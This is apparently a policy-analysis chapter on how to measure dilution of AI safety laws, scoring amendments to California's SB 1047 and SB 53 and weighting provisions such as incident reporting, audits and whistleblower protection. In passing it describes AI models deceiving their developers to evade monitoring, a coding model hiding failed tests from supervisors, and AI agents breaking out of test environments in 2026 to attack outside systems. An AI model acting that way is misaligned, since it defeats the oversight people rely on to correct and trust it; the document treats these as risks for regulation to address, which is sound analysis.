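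The probabilities are the weak point. People who know how a negotiation ended tend to think the ending was always likely, so the estimates should come from what people said at the time or from similar past laws. Even then they will be rough, because press reports at the time conflicted. After the three governments' paper, Agence Europe wrote that a tiered compromise seemed to be receding, and Euractiv had reported that the whole law was at risk. But a Reuters report in Euronews' *EU AI Act* (2023) said the three governments' agreement was expected to speed up the negotiations.

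Comparing the final law with the expected outcome can also hide dilution. If everyone expects lobbyists to gut a bill and they do, the law matches expectations and gets a retained value of 1. Opponents also ask for more than they expect to get. The three governments may have done so in their paper, which in the example makes an unchanged final law look like a success. To measure the effect of a lobbying campaign or a late demand, the analyst should therefore use the outcome expected before it began.

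Stanford CRFM's proposal of 1 December 2023 is a useful check, because it was an attempt to find a middle position while the outcome was still open. The centre said that the proposal was not its idea of ideal regulation. Like the final act, it had two tiers, with adversarial testing, incident reports and cybersecurity for the upper one. It also had several things that the final act lacks:

- compulsory outside audits for the upper tier
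- registration of every foundation model
- a detailed public report on each model, where the final act sends most of the documentation to regulators and business customers

Compared with this middle position, the final act is weaker mainly in what outsiders can see and check. But Stanford CRFM was not predicting the final text, and it had previously argued for more transparency, so its middle position may have leaned toward transparency.

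## Telling weakening from repair: California's SB 1047

After choosing a baseline, an analyst still has to decide which differences from it are losses and which are repairs. SB 1047 is a good bill for telling the two apart because supporters, opponents and legislative staff all wrote down their reasons at the time. The bill's cover page and the bill tracker LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) together show at least nine amended versions between 7 February 2024, when Senator Scott Wiener introduced it, and the final votes on 28 and 29 August. Because Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, the last text to compare is the one the legislature passed.

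| Provision | Introduced, February | Committee version, June | Passed, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations, or similar performance | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million | Same as June |
| Copies that others retrain | Original developer answers for all | Retrainer answers from 3 × 10^25 operations | Same, if retraining also costs over $10 million |
| Shutdown | All copies held by "a person" | Copies the developer controls | Same as June |
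| Standard for safety plans | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care |
| Perjury | For claims of exemption | For all certifications | None |
| Regulator | Frontier Model Division | Division under a board of five | Existing agency under a board of nine |
| Fines | For any violation | For any violation | Only after harm or with imminent risk |
| Outside audits | "As appropriate" | Certificate before release, from 2028 | Yearly report, from 2026 |

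### Which models and copies the bill covered

The first version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations and any model likely to perform about as well as one trained with that much computation in 2024. Senator Scott Wiener's office promised in *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence* that startups with "less potent models" would have no duties. The performance clause made that promise hard to keep, because training methods improve and a small company might soon match a giant 2024 model at low cost.

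By June the performance clause was gone, and the bill covered a new model only if it used more than 10^26 operations and its computing cost more than $100 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) cited the cost threshold as proof that the requirements were "not onerous" and stressed that only the legislature could change it. The committee didn't identify anyone who had asked for the threshold in its 36-page analysis, but it did include the best criticism of it, which is that if the cost of 10^26 operations fell below $100 million and such models proved dangerous, the legislature would have to pass another law to cover them.

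The first version of SB 1047 made a model's original developer responsible for every modified copy, including those that others had fine-tuned (trained further on new data). The California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a group of trade associations, objected that this would impede open-source release because developers would be liable for uses they could not control. The early June text shifted responsibility to anyone who fine-tuned a model using more than 25 percent of the original computation. The committee changed this threshold to a fixed 3 × 10^25 operations.

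The committee doubted its own threshold, under which the original developer was responsible even for copies that others had retrained with nearly a third of the original computation. Leaked and possibly unreliable figures put GPT-4's original training at 13 trillion tokens, or word fragments. OpenAI's guidance suggested that 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, begin to change how a model behaves. That is one part in 65 million of the original training data. The committee therefore let the regulator adjust the threshold from 2027.

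In July, Anthropic (2024) asked for a threshold of $10 million or 10 percent of the original model's cost, whichever was greater. The August amendments added a flat $10 million floor. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the floor was meant to protect open-source developers and that no agency could alter it. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, 3 × 10^25 cost $30 million, which is above the floor, so the floor would have made no difference at first. It would have mattered later if computing became much cheaper or the regulator wanted a much lower threshold.

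The final wording also seems to contain a drafting error. Under the text that passed, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (California Legislature, 2024), a fine-tuned copy counts as a derivative of the original only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, a model whose safeguards someone removed for $50,000 would be neither a new covered model nor a derivative of the old one. This was probably an accident, since Calvin describes the floor only as relief for the person doing the fine-tuning. Other clauses would have limited the damage by requiring the developer's safety plan to assess the risks of later modifications.

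The shutdown duty at first applied to all copies on devices "within custody, control, or possession of a person", and "a person" could have meant anyone who had downloaded the model. The Chamber argued that developers would have to build a switch into the model itself, and it called an early attempt to narrow the duty "altogether insufficient". The committee limited the duty to training and to the model and copies that the developer controls, so that a developer could put the switch in its own hardware. Under the final text, developers must also consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

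### What developers had to promise

Until August, a safety plan had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning mass casualties, damage of $500 million or comparably grave harm. The final bill instead required developers to take "reasonable care", which shifted the standard from the result to what a sensible developer would have done. Calvin justified the change by saying that models can behave in unexpected ways and that reasonable care is the most common standard in existing liability law.

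Anthropic had objected to fines for plans that gave too little assurance, and had asked that courts consider the quality of a company's plan when deciding whether it had taken reasonable care. The final bill included such a clause. The practical difference between reasonable assurance and reasonable care is probably modest, because the June text already stated that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty".

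Edits to the ban on releasing dangerous models may have mattered more. Early versions required developers to "refrain" from release if an unreasonable risk remained. The committee worried that this only required them to try, so it prohibited release outright if there was an unreasonable risk that a model "can cause or enable" critical harm. The final wording is "will cause or materially enable". Calvin says "materially" was added to spare a developer whose model gave a criminal no real help. He does not list the change from "can" to "will", which shifts the test from what a model is able to do to what is likely to happen.

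The California Legislature broadened the perjury clause before removing it. In the first version, perjury applied when a developer certified that a model was safe enough to be exempt from the main duties. The text of 16 April extended it to the yearly certificate of compliance that a senior officer had to sign. The Chamber complained of "potential criminal liability", and Anthropic asked for legal terms like "perjury" to be removed as inessential to the bill's aims. The August text has no perjury clause. According to Calvin, existing law on submitting false documents to a public agency would still have applied.

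### Who would have enforced it

The bill proposed a new office, the Frontier Model Division, to write safety standards, read the yearly certificates and advise the attorney general. In June the committee gave it power over the computing thresholds and the accreditation of auditors. Anthropic objected that the division had a "broad yet vague" mandate and no first-hand experience of developing frontier models. The August amendments removed the division from the bill, and Calvin cited worries about "excessive institutional overhead".

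Most of the Division's important work moved to other bodies. The existing Government Operations Agency took over the thresholds, the safety guidance and the rules for auditors. The auditor rules became binding, whereas the Division's guidance had been optional. The supervising board grew from five members to nine, adding expertise in weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety, and the final text barred members from having a financial interest in a company the board regulates. Removing the Division therefore eliminated a dedicated staff but few of the bill's main powers.

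Critics reacted most strongly to the attorney general's loss of power to sue before harm. Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* overstated this loss by reporting that the state could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. The final text limits fines to cases of harm to people or property, or imminent risk to public safety, but it lets the attorney general ask a court to stop any violation, even a harmless one. The first version allowed fines for any violation but limited most court orders to cases of harm or imminent risk. Anthropic (2024) complained to Newsom in August that the attorney general "retains broad authority to enforce the entire bill via injunctive relief". That authority might have been narrow in practice, since Calvin points out that California courts grant such orders only against acts that threaten irreparable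 injury.

### Four tests for an amendment

The **coverage test** is whether an amendment takes a risk, a model or a company out of the law's reach. An analyst can usually tell by reading the two texts.

The **cost test** is whether the amendment cuts the law's cost by more than it cuts protection. The two cuts can be compared as percentages or in dollars. Suppose a provision costs companies $10 million a year and prevents $40 million of expected harm. After an amendment, it costs $4 million and prevents $30 million. Cost has fallen by 60 percent and protection by 25 percent, so the provision has become more efficient. But the amendment saves $6 million and gives up $10 million of protection, so the public is worse off. The dollar comparison is better, though it requires an estimate of harm that nobody can make precisely.

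Dilution means a fall in how far a law achieves its aim. Companies' costs can count toward this because one of SB 1047's stated aims is to keep AI innovation accessible to academic researchers and startups. The legislature kept that aim in the bill's opening findings from the first version to the last. An amendment that lowers costs for startups therefore serves part of the bill's aim. One that only saves money for the largest developers does not, and if it lowers protection, it dilutes the bill even when the saving justifies the loss of protection.

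The **shared-aim test** is whether someone who shares the bill's aim would accept the change. Almost everyone claims to share that aim. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) called protecting Californians "a laudable goal" in a letter opposing the bill. Sponsors are a better guide, but they accept cuts they dislike to save a bill, so it helps to ask whether a sponsor would have wanted the change even if the votes and the governor's signature had been certain.

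The **court test** is whether the law needs the change to survive a legal challenge. A judge may refuse to enforce a duty that nobody can perform, or one so vague that a company can't tell what it forbids. Passing the test is a strong reason to call a change a repair, but failing it proves little, because most repairs have nothing to do with the courts. SB 1047 never took effect, so any results for its changes are guesses.

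### Four amendments

| Amendment | Takes a risk out of coverage? | Saves more than it gives up? | Acceptable to someone who shares the aim? | Needed in court? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown only for copies the developer controls | Hardly | Yes | Yes | Possibly | Repair |
| Perjury clause removed | No | Unclear | Only as a concession | No | Slight weakening |
| $10 million floor for fine-tuning | Yes, as worded | Not at first | The floor, but not the wording | No | Weakening, probably accidental |
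| $100 million cost threshold | Yes | Yes in 2024, doubtful later | Supporters could disagree | No | Disputed |

The change to the shutdown duty comes closest to a pure repair. No developer can switch off a copy on a stranger's computer, so narrowing the duty removed almost nothing that developers could have done. Read strictly, the old wording would have ruled out releasing the weights of a covered model, which some people who worry about catastrophes would have welcomed. But the bill addressed dangerous releases more directly by banning the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk.

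Removing the perjury clause left the bill's coverage unchanged, but it removed a personal threat to executives tempted to sign a false certificate. How much deterrence was lost depends on how often prosecutors would have used the clause and how much existing law on false documents overlaps with it. Honest executives may also have feared prosecution for a mistake, and reducing that risk has some value. The loss of deterrence looks small, but a sponsor who already had the votes would have had little reason to make the change.

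The fine-tuning floor fails the cost test. At 2024 prices it relieved nobody, because anyone above the computing threshold would already have spent about $30 million. But its wording would have reduced the original developer's responsibility for cheaply modified copies as soon as the bill took effect. Rewriting one clause would have fixed this without changing the relief for small developers.

The tests give different results for the cost threshold. The coverage test suggests a weakening, because a model above 10^26 operations is exempt if the computing cost little enough. The cost test suggests a repair, at least in 2024. Encode Justice, a youth-led advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, told the committee that models of this size would cost at least $100 million and did not yet publicly exist. The threshold therefore excluded almost nothing at the time, and a startup could check it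 against a budget instead of arguing about benchmarks. Supporters could disagree about the threshold in good faith, depending on how fast they expected prices to fall and how willing they thought a later legislature would be to act. When the tests conflict like this, an analyst should report both results instead of averaging them.

### Who asked for the change

Anthropic's July letter requested 15 changes. By a rough count, the final bill adopted five in full, including the removal of perjury and of a rule on uniform pricing, and six in part, such as the limits on fines before harm. The four it left out would have allowed 15 days rather than 72 hours to report an incident, removed the rule that cloud companies must identify customers who buy enough computing to train a covered model, narrowed the whistleblower protections, and deleted a catch-all category of critical harm. Anthropic described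 the new text as "halfway" between the original and its proposal. According to TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*, Wiener also said that the amendments did not reflect everything the company had asked for.

As with the lobbying over SB 53, a company's request is some evidence that an amendment weakens a bill. One forum commenter, in *What's the evidence that this document is real / written by Anthropic?*, found it "particularly concerning" that the company wanted to punish catastrophes instead of deciding in advance how to prevent them. But companies also ask for real repairs. Suppose half of a bill's amendments weaken it and half repair it, and that companies ask for 80 percent of the weakening amendments and 50 percent of the repairs. Then 0.40 ÷ (0.40 + 0.25), or about 62 percent, of the amendments they ask for weaken the bill.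 Knowing that companies asked for an amendment raises the estimated chance that it weakens the bill from 50 to 62 percent, which is useful but far from proof.

A complaint from an opponent made SB 1047 stricter. Early versions let developers claim an exemption from most duties by certifying that a model would have no dangerous abilities. The Chamber of Commerce pointed out that developers had to decide this before training, when there was no model to test. The committee agreed that this was confusing and removed the exemption, so every developer of a covered model had to plan for and assess its risks.

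Support from the other side is not decisive either. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund defended the August changes, but it was a sponsor trying to get the bill signed. The changes also won over few opponents. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI opposed the amended bill because it wanted federal rules, and that Nancy Pelosi and San Francisco's mayor also opposed it. Anthropic told Newsom that the benefits now "likely outweigh" the costs, though it was not certain. When it endorsed SB 53 a year later, it still criticized the "prescriptive technical mandates" in the 2024 effort. Newsom objected mainly that the bill chose models by size, which the August amendments had not changed.

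### The cost threshold after 2024

Later events can show whether a fix worked, though a reasonable fix may fail through bad luck. Judging the cost threshold in hindsight is fair because the committee predicted its weakness in June 2024.

The bill valued computing at average cloud prices at the start of training. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Training with 10^26 operations then takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $139 million, so the bill covers the model. If the price per operation halves, the same training costs about $69 million and the bill doesn't cover the model. A developer could then use up to about 1.4 × 10^26 operations before the bill applied. From 2026 the $100 million threshold would also have risen with inflation, so this limit would have grown a little each year.

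This would probably not have mattered for the largest companies. In June 2024 the committee believed that the most advanced models used about a tenth of the bill's computation threshold. New York's amended act uses the same 10^26 threshold, and the San Francisco Public Press counted five companies under it. Those companies can spend far more than $100 million on a single model, so their flagship models of 2025 and 2026 would probably have met both of the bill's thresholds.

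Efficient models were the most likely to fall outside the bill. The best-known example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, whose developer put the computing cost of the final training run at under $6 million. The model was also far below 10^26 operations, so it would have been excluded even without the cost threshold. The deleted performance clause might have covered it, or at least its stronger successors.

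The old performance clause was also flawed because its standard was fixed at what 10^26 operations could achieve in 2024. As training improved, the clause would have reached smaller developers, and in time it might have covered most serious models. Events since 2024 therefore weaken the case for the cost threshold but do little to strengthen the case for the old clause. A performance test that the regulator could update might have avoided both problems, but the agency could update only the numbers of operations.

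The narrower shutdown duty has held up better. When AI agents broke out of their test environments in 2026, their developers apparently still controlled the underlying models, so the June wording would have been enough for those cases.

### The coder's politics

Someone could object that sorting amendments this way only makes the coder's opinions look rigorous. A coder who thinks AI catastrophes are science fiction will see most cuts as repairs, while one who expects a catastrophe within five years will see most of them as losses. Both can apply the four tests carefully without changing their minds.

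The objection is strongest against the cost and shared-aim tests. The cost test requires putting a value on disasters that have never happened, and the shared-aim test requires judging who sincerely shares the aim. The objection is weaker against the coverage test, because coders of any politics can verify that the final bill leaves out a 10^26-operation model that cost $60 million to train.

Blind coding removes some of the bias if the coders also don't know who asked for a change. It works well for small edits to words such as "can" and "will". As with the RAISE Act, it works badly for provisions that coders will recognise, such as the Frontier Model Division or the $100 million threshold.

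For the well-known provisions, it is better to choose coders who openly disagree about the bill, perhaps one from a group that sponsored it and one from a trade association that opposed it. Both should judge each amendment against the bill's stated aim, even if one of them thinks that aim is misguided. Suppose they sort 20 amendments and agree that 6 weakened the bill and 8 repaired it. They disagree on the other 6 (30 percent), so the study should report that between 6 and 12 amendments weakened the bill. Some of this disagreement would remain even with a clearer codebook, because it is about values.

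Coders with opposing views can still make the same mistake. A sponsor's lawyer and an industry reader could both have read the $10 million floor in the fine-tuning clause as relief for small developers and missed its effect on the original developer's responsibility. Asking each coder to work through a concrete case, such as the $50,000 copy with its safeguards removed, would make such errors easier to catch.

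## Weighting provisions by their effect on risk: California's SB 53

To show how much each weakening amendment matters, an analyst has to weight each provision by how much risk it removes. Sorting amendments into losses and repairs doesn't show this, and strictness scores count every point alike. SB 53 is a good law to try this weighting on because most of the argument about it concerns four provisions: published safety plans, incident reports, outside audits and whistleblower protection.

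### The edits of September 2025

The baseline here is the version that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection approved on 16 July 2025, when the bill was at its strongest. The committee had agreed several additions with Senator Scott Wiener. They included yearly audits from 2030, a 24-hour deadline for alerting the authorities to incidents that threaten lives, and a lower bar for a catastrophe, with more than 50 victims instead of more than 100. (The San Francisco Public Press dates the change to 50 to September, but the July text already has it.)

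LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records two more rounds of amendments, on 2 and 5 September, about a week before the final votes. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis for a second hearing on 11 September, attributes them to "opposition concerns" and lists 13 ways in which the bill became narrower to meet those concerns. They include dropping the audits, limiting some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm, and removing contractors from the whistleblower protections.

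In CalMatters' transcript of that hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), Wiener goes through the main changes without mentioning any of these three. The members had the written list, though, and approved the bill 12 to 1. Adam Billen of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, told them that the amendments came from negotiations with the governor's administration and other stakeholders and brought the bill closer to the recommendations of the governor's expert group. But removing the audits moved the bill away from those recommendations, which included outside assessment.

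| Provision | July 2025 | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Developers with revenue above $100 million describe it "in specific detail" | Developers with revenue above $500 million describe how they approach ten topics |
| Risks from models in internal use | Developer publishes its assessments | Developer sends the state confidential summaries |
| Incident reports | Five kinds, three of which need no harm | Four kinds, one of which needs no harm |
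| Audits | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors, unpaid advisers and board members | Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Redactions in published plans | Allowed, without state review | Same |

The state's lack of power to read what companies black out (last row) is a real weakness, but it predates the September edits, which are often blamed for it. The July text had nearly the same clause. It is a loss only compared with SB 1047, which gave the attorney general access to unredacted plans. The July text did let auditors see everything a company produced to comply with the law, so removing the audits also removed the only outsiders who could have read the blacked-out parts.

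Some edits made the bill stricter. The enacted law explicitly requires large developers to comply with their own safety plans, called *frameworks* in the law, and to review them every year. The July text did not cover developers with revenue below $100 million. The enacted law requires those that train above the computing threshold to report incidents and publish a short report on each new model.

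### What counts as an incident

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the enacted text, defines a critical safety incident as any of four events:

- theft of a frontier model's weights, or opening or changing them without permission, but only if this "results in death or bodily injury"
- actual harm from a catastrophic risk
- a developer's loss of control over a frontier model, again only if someone is killed or injured
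- a model's use of "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk"

The Public Press summed up the rule on stolen weights as "no harm, no need to report". That is accurate for theft, but developers must report deception even if it causes no harm, as under New York's copy of the definition. Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, whether or not there has been harm.

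The enacted clause on deception is still narrower than the July version, which had no condition about catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The July text might have required a company to report that a coding model had been hiding failed tests from its supervisors, but the enacted law probably doesn't. This edit can be defended as a repair, since an office that receives hundreds of trivial reports may overlook a serious one.

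The edit that removed property damage is harder to defend. The July text covered a loss of control that damaged property. Under the enacted law, a developer whose model escaped its control and wiped out a bank's records, at a cost of $200 million, would not have to report it unless someone was hurt or the deception clause applied.

The September edits deleted a fifth kind of incident from the July text. Developers would have had to tell the state the first time a model reached one of the developer's own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and this report would have come earlier than any other in the bill.

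### From a duty to lower risk

Weighting a provision starts with tracing how it would reduce risk. A duty to report stolen model weights helps only if the company notices the theft, realises that it must report it and does so in time, and if somebody then uses the warning to prevent harm. Suppose, as an invented example, that these four steps have probabilities of 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. Their product is about 0.19, so the duty would prevent the harm in roughly one in five thefts that would otherwise lead to it.

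Under the enacted law, a company can wait to report until someone has been hurt. If that cuts the chance of a timely report from 0.9 to 0.1, the product of the probabilities falls to about 0.02, a ninth of what it was. The example also suggests that a shorter deadline would achieve little unless the state became better at acting on warnings, which is the weakest step in the July version.

Next, the analyst estimates each path's share of the baseline's total risk reduction. These shares are the weights, and they add up to 1. The analyst then multiplies each weight by a strictness score. Unlike the New York scores, which ran from 0 to 3, this score is the fraction of the July baseline's strictness that remains, from 0 to 1.

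retained value = the sum of (weight × score) over all provisions

One provision may need several judgements to arrive at its score. This is one way to score incident reporting:

| Kind of incident in the July text | Fraction kept | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | 0.1 | Only after death or injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | 1 | Nearly unchanged |
| Loss of control | 0.5 | Property damage no longer counts |
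| Deception of the developer | 0.4 | Must show higher catastrophic risk |
| First reaching a dangerous capability | 0 | Deleted |
| **Average** | **0.4** | |

The average treats the five kinds as equally valuable, which is doubtful, because the state would probably learn of a catastrophe that killed 50 people without a required report. A coder who cares only about early warning would leave that row out, which would lower the score to 0.25.

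### Weights from expert surveys

Nobody has measured how much risk any of these provisions removes, so expert opinion is the next best source. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 76 experts about 27 measures that AI developers could take. The experts rated how far they agreed that each measure would reduce four risks: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, harmful bias, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Uuk and colleagues took the measures from the research literature and refined the list after 15 people rated an earlier set of 37 before a workshop.

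| Measure | Experts who agreed that it would work (lowest to highest of the four risks) |
|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessment before release | 70–86% |
| Third-party audits of models before release | 62–87% |
| Outside assessment of how companies test | 63–83% |
| Whistleblower protections | 66–75% |
| Risk committees, internal audit teams and similar governance | 59–79% |

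The first three were also the ones experts chose most often when they put together a preferred combination. These results support the critics of SB 53, since the September edits removed one of the three and cut back another.

The percentages are a poor source of weights, though, because they show how many experts think a measure works, not how much it achieves. A measure that every expert thought would help slightly would score 100 percent. Published frameworks are not among the survey's leading measures, so risk assessment before release has to stand in for them. Scaling the midpoints of the four ranges to add up to 1 gives weights between 0.23 and 0.27. These are nearly equal, so the survey does little to rank the provisions.

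The survey's measures also differ from the provisions in the bill. In the survey, incident reporting includes near-misses, so the experts endorsed a measure much closer to the July text than to the enacted law. The survey's audits are safety assessments done before a model's release by outsiders with enough access to test it properly. Under the July bill, auditors would have checked once a year whether a company had followed its own plan and whether the plan was clear enough for them to judge that. An expert could reasonably favor the survey's kind of audit and have little faith in the bill's.

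Uuk and colleagues told the experts to assume that the law would require each measure, that companies would carry it out well and that competent regulators would oversee it. If poor enforcement halved the effect of every provision in both texts, the law would prevent half as much harm, but the retained value would stay the same because it is a ratio. However, poor enforcement would probably weaken provisions that rely on the state to act, such as incident reports, more than others, and the assumption would then distort the result.

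Of the experts in the sample, 41 percent came from universities, 39 percent from nonprofits and only 8 percent from industry. Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, whose researcher Alexandra Tsalidis criticised SB 53's rule on stolen weights. Nearly all the experts thought audits were technically feasible. But the industry's main doubt was whether there would be enough qualified auditors, which is why the committee had delayed the audits until 2030.

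Popularity with legislators is also a poor basis for weighting provisions. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes an emerging consensus on regulating frontier models through published safety frameworks, with bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as well. These frameworks may be popular partly because they cost companies little, so their popularity doesn't show how much risk they remove.

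### An illustrative calculation

The weights and scores below are illustrative, and other analysts would choose different ones.

| Provision | Weight | Score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published frameworks | 0.35 | 1 | 0.35 |
| Incident reports | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.10 |
| Audits | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Whistleblower protection | 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.09 |
| **Retained value** | **1.00** | | **0.54** |

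On these numbers, the enacted law keeps a little over half of the July text's risk reduction.

The score of 1 for frameworks is generous, because developers no longer have to describe their plans in specific detail or explain in their reports why they decided to release a model. California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the analysis for the Assembly's final vote, quotes a letter from three industry groups that welcomes the amendments to "the level of detail required" while still asking for changes. The yearly review and the explicit duty to comply support the score of 1, but 0.8 would be just as defensible and would bring the total down to 0.47.

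The whistleblower score depends on what the law protects. The enacted text of SB 53 protects a covered employee who reasonably believes that the company's activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53. Neither requires harm to have occurred. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) compares SB 53 with federal laws for aviation, cars and railroads, and concludes that it protects workers "only after the occurrence of harm". The enacted text contradicts this conclusion, as does the paper's own table, which lists a predicted catastrophe among the things an employee can report.

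He is right that the law protects fewer people than the July text would have. It excludes contractors and omits a July clause that would have barred contracts from preventing disclosures by outside firms working on catastrophic risk. Employees outside safety roles can still report violations of SB 53 under California's general labor law, but they probably have less protection if they report a danger that breaks no law. The industry groups argued that existing law already covered AI whistleblowers. If they were largely right, this provision should have a lower weight, because the bill would have added little even in July.

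### Provisions that depend on one another

Adding up the rows assumes that each provision works equally well whatever happens to the others, which is plainly untrue of frameworks and audits. A company has more reason to keep its promises if it knows an auditor will check its conduct against them. If frameworks are only half as effective without audits, their contribution falls from 0.35 to 0.175, and the retained value falls to 0.175 + 0.10 + 0.09, or about 0.37.

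The lower figure depends on a stronger assumption than it first appears to. Frameworks and audits together carry a weight of 0.60 in the July text. The retained value is 0.37 only if frameworks alone deliver 29 percent of what the pair would deliver, and 0.54 only if they deliver 58 percent. The higher share is more plausible if frameworks work mainly through reputation, because journalists, customers and rival companies read them, and the lower one is more plausible if a company could quietly break its promises for years.

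An analyst could also count the same loss twice. The July audits would have checked only whether a company followed its own framework, so their whole value lay in making frameworks work better. An analyst who meant the 0.25 to include that value has already subtracted the loss, and should not also halve the value assigned to frameworks. The safest method is to ask an expert directly how much frameworks would achieve with audits and how much without them, instead of weighting the two separately.

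Provisions can also partly substitute for one another. An employee on a safety team who sees the company ignore its framework can tell the attorney general, doing part of what an auditor would have done. Whistleblower protection may matter more now that the audits are gone. If its contribution rose from 0.09 to 0.12, the retained value would rise from 0.37 to about 0.40.

The audits in the July text would not have begun until 2030, so removing them made no difference for the first four years. For those years the July baseline scores only 0.75 on the original scale, and the enacted law keeps 0.54 ÷ 0.75, or 0.72, of its value. If frameworks are half as valuable without audits, that discount applies to both texts and the ratio falls to 0.63. People who expect the most dangerous models to arrive before 2030 therefore have less reason to worry about the audits and more reason to worry about the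 incident reports. Their estimates should also allow for the chance that a later legislature would have moved the audits earlier or repealed them.

The table shows how the result changes with these choices. The weights are in the order frameworks, incident reports, audits and whistleblowers.

| Assumption | Frameworks keep full value without audits | Frameworks keep half |
|---|---|---|
| Illustrative weights (0.35, 0.25, 0.25, 0.15) | 0.54 | 0.37 |
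| Weights from the survey's midpoints | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Frameworks matter most (0.50, 0.20, 0.15, 0.15) | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Outside checks matter most (0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.15) | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Illustrative weights, incident reports score 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Illustrative weights, years before 2030 only | 0.72 | 0.63 |

The results range from 0.31 to 0.72, which is too wide to support a claim that SB 53 kept "half" of the July text's value but narrow enough to rule out some positions. With the scores above, an analyst would have to give frameworks at least about 70 percent of the weight to find that the law kept 0.8 of that value. The interaction between frameworks and audits matters as much as the choice of weights. In the first row of the table, the interaction alone lowers the result by 0.17.

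### What companies would have done anyway

A provision reduces risk only to the extent that it changes what companies do. Anthropic's letter of support, in the same analysis by the California Legislature, says that SB 53 "would formalize practices" that Anthropic and many other frontier companies already followed, and says that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft have similar approaches. The bill's sponsors made the same point in its favor. A coalition letter in Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) calls the requirements "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing".

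If 60 percent of the frameworks' benefit would have come without any law, their weight falls from 0.35 to 0.14, and the weights add up to 0.79. The retained value becomes (0.14 + 0.10 + 0.09) ÷ 0.79, or about 0.42. This weakens the argument that the enacted law held up well because it kept the frameworks, since they were the only part it kept in full and the part companies were most willing to do.

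Anthropic argues in its letter that companies with increasingly powerful models could face growing pressure to cut back their voluntary safety and disclosure programs to compete, and that a legal duty prevents this. By that argument, frameworks deserve a low weight while companies behave well and a high one if competition gets worse. This seems the best reason to keep their weight near 0.35, though it depends on a forecast of how companies would behave.

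### The first year

SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, but the public can see little of what it has produced. Incident reports, summaries of internal risk assessments and whistleblowers' reports are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymous, aggregated information about incidents each year, starting in January 2027, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblowers' reports. Until then, the public cannot tell how many reports of either kind have been made.

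Even those summaries may be hard to interpret. If the first one contains no incidents, it could mean that nothing serious happened, that the definition is too narrow, or that companies failed to report. Summaries under the July version of the bill would have been easier to interpret, because they would have included thefts and newly dangerous models whether or not anyone had been hurt.

Frameworks and reports on new models are public, so anyone can compare what a company promised with what it later says it did. Outsiders can complain about a mismatch, but only the attorney general can sue. Some breaches will never show up in published documents, and the missing audits matter most for those. The existence of the frameworks is weak evidence that the law works, because the leading companies had published similar documents before it passed.

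The best test so far is the series of break-outs in 2026, when AI agents attacked other companies' systems. Unless someone was injured, SB 53 would have required a report only if a model had deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The July text would have covered any loss of control that damaged property, which these intrusions may or may not have done. The incidents became public anyway, so the lack of a duty to report mattered less than it would for an incident that a company kept secret. They still suggest that 0.25 is not too high a weight for incident reports, and that a score of 0.4 may be too high for the remaining duty.

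The official response also suggests that the provisions cut in the September edits mattered. Governor Gavin Newsom's administration took part in the negotiations that ended with the removal of the audits. A year later, his proposals for a stronger law included mandatory outside testing of models.

Ziosi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in their November 2026 Carnegie Endowment report, where they call for California to strengthen outside assessment and incident reporting, among other things. They note that since SB 53 passed, models have exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. In the illustrative calculation, audits and incident reports account for half of the weight and about 87 percent of the loss.

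This agreement is not fully independent evidence, because Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who belongs to the report's writing group, also co-led the governor's expert group, which had recommended outside assessment and incident reporting. Ziosi and colleagues also name a gap that no version of SB 53 addressed directly, the possibility that AI systems will fully automate AI research and improve themselves very quickly. Comparing the law with its own July draft can't reveal this gap, because the draft had it too.

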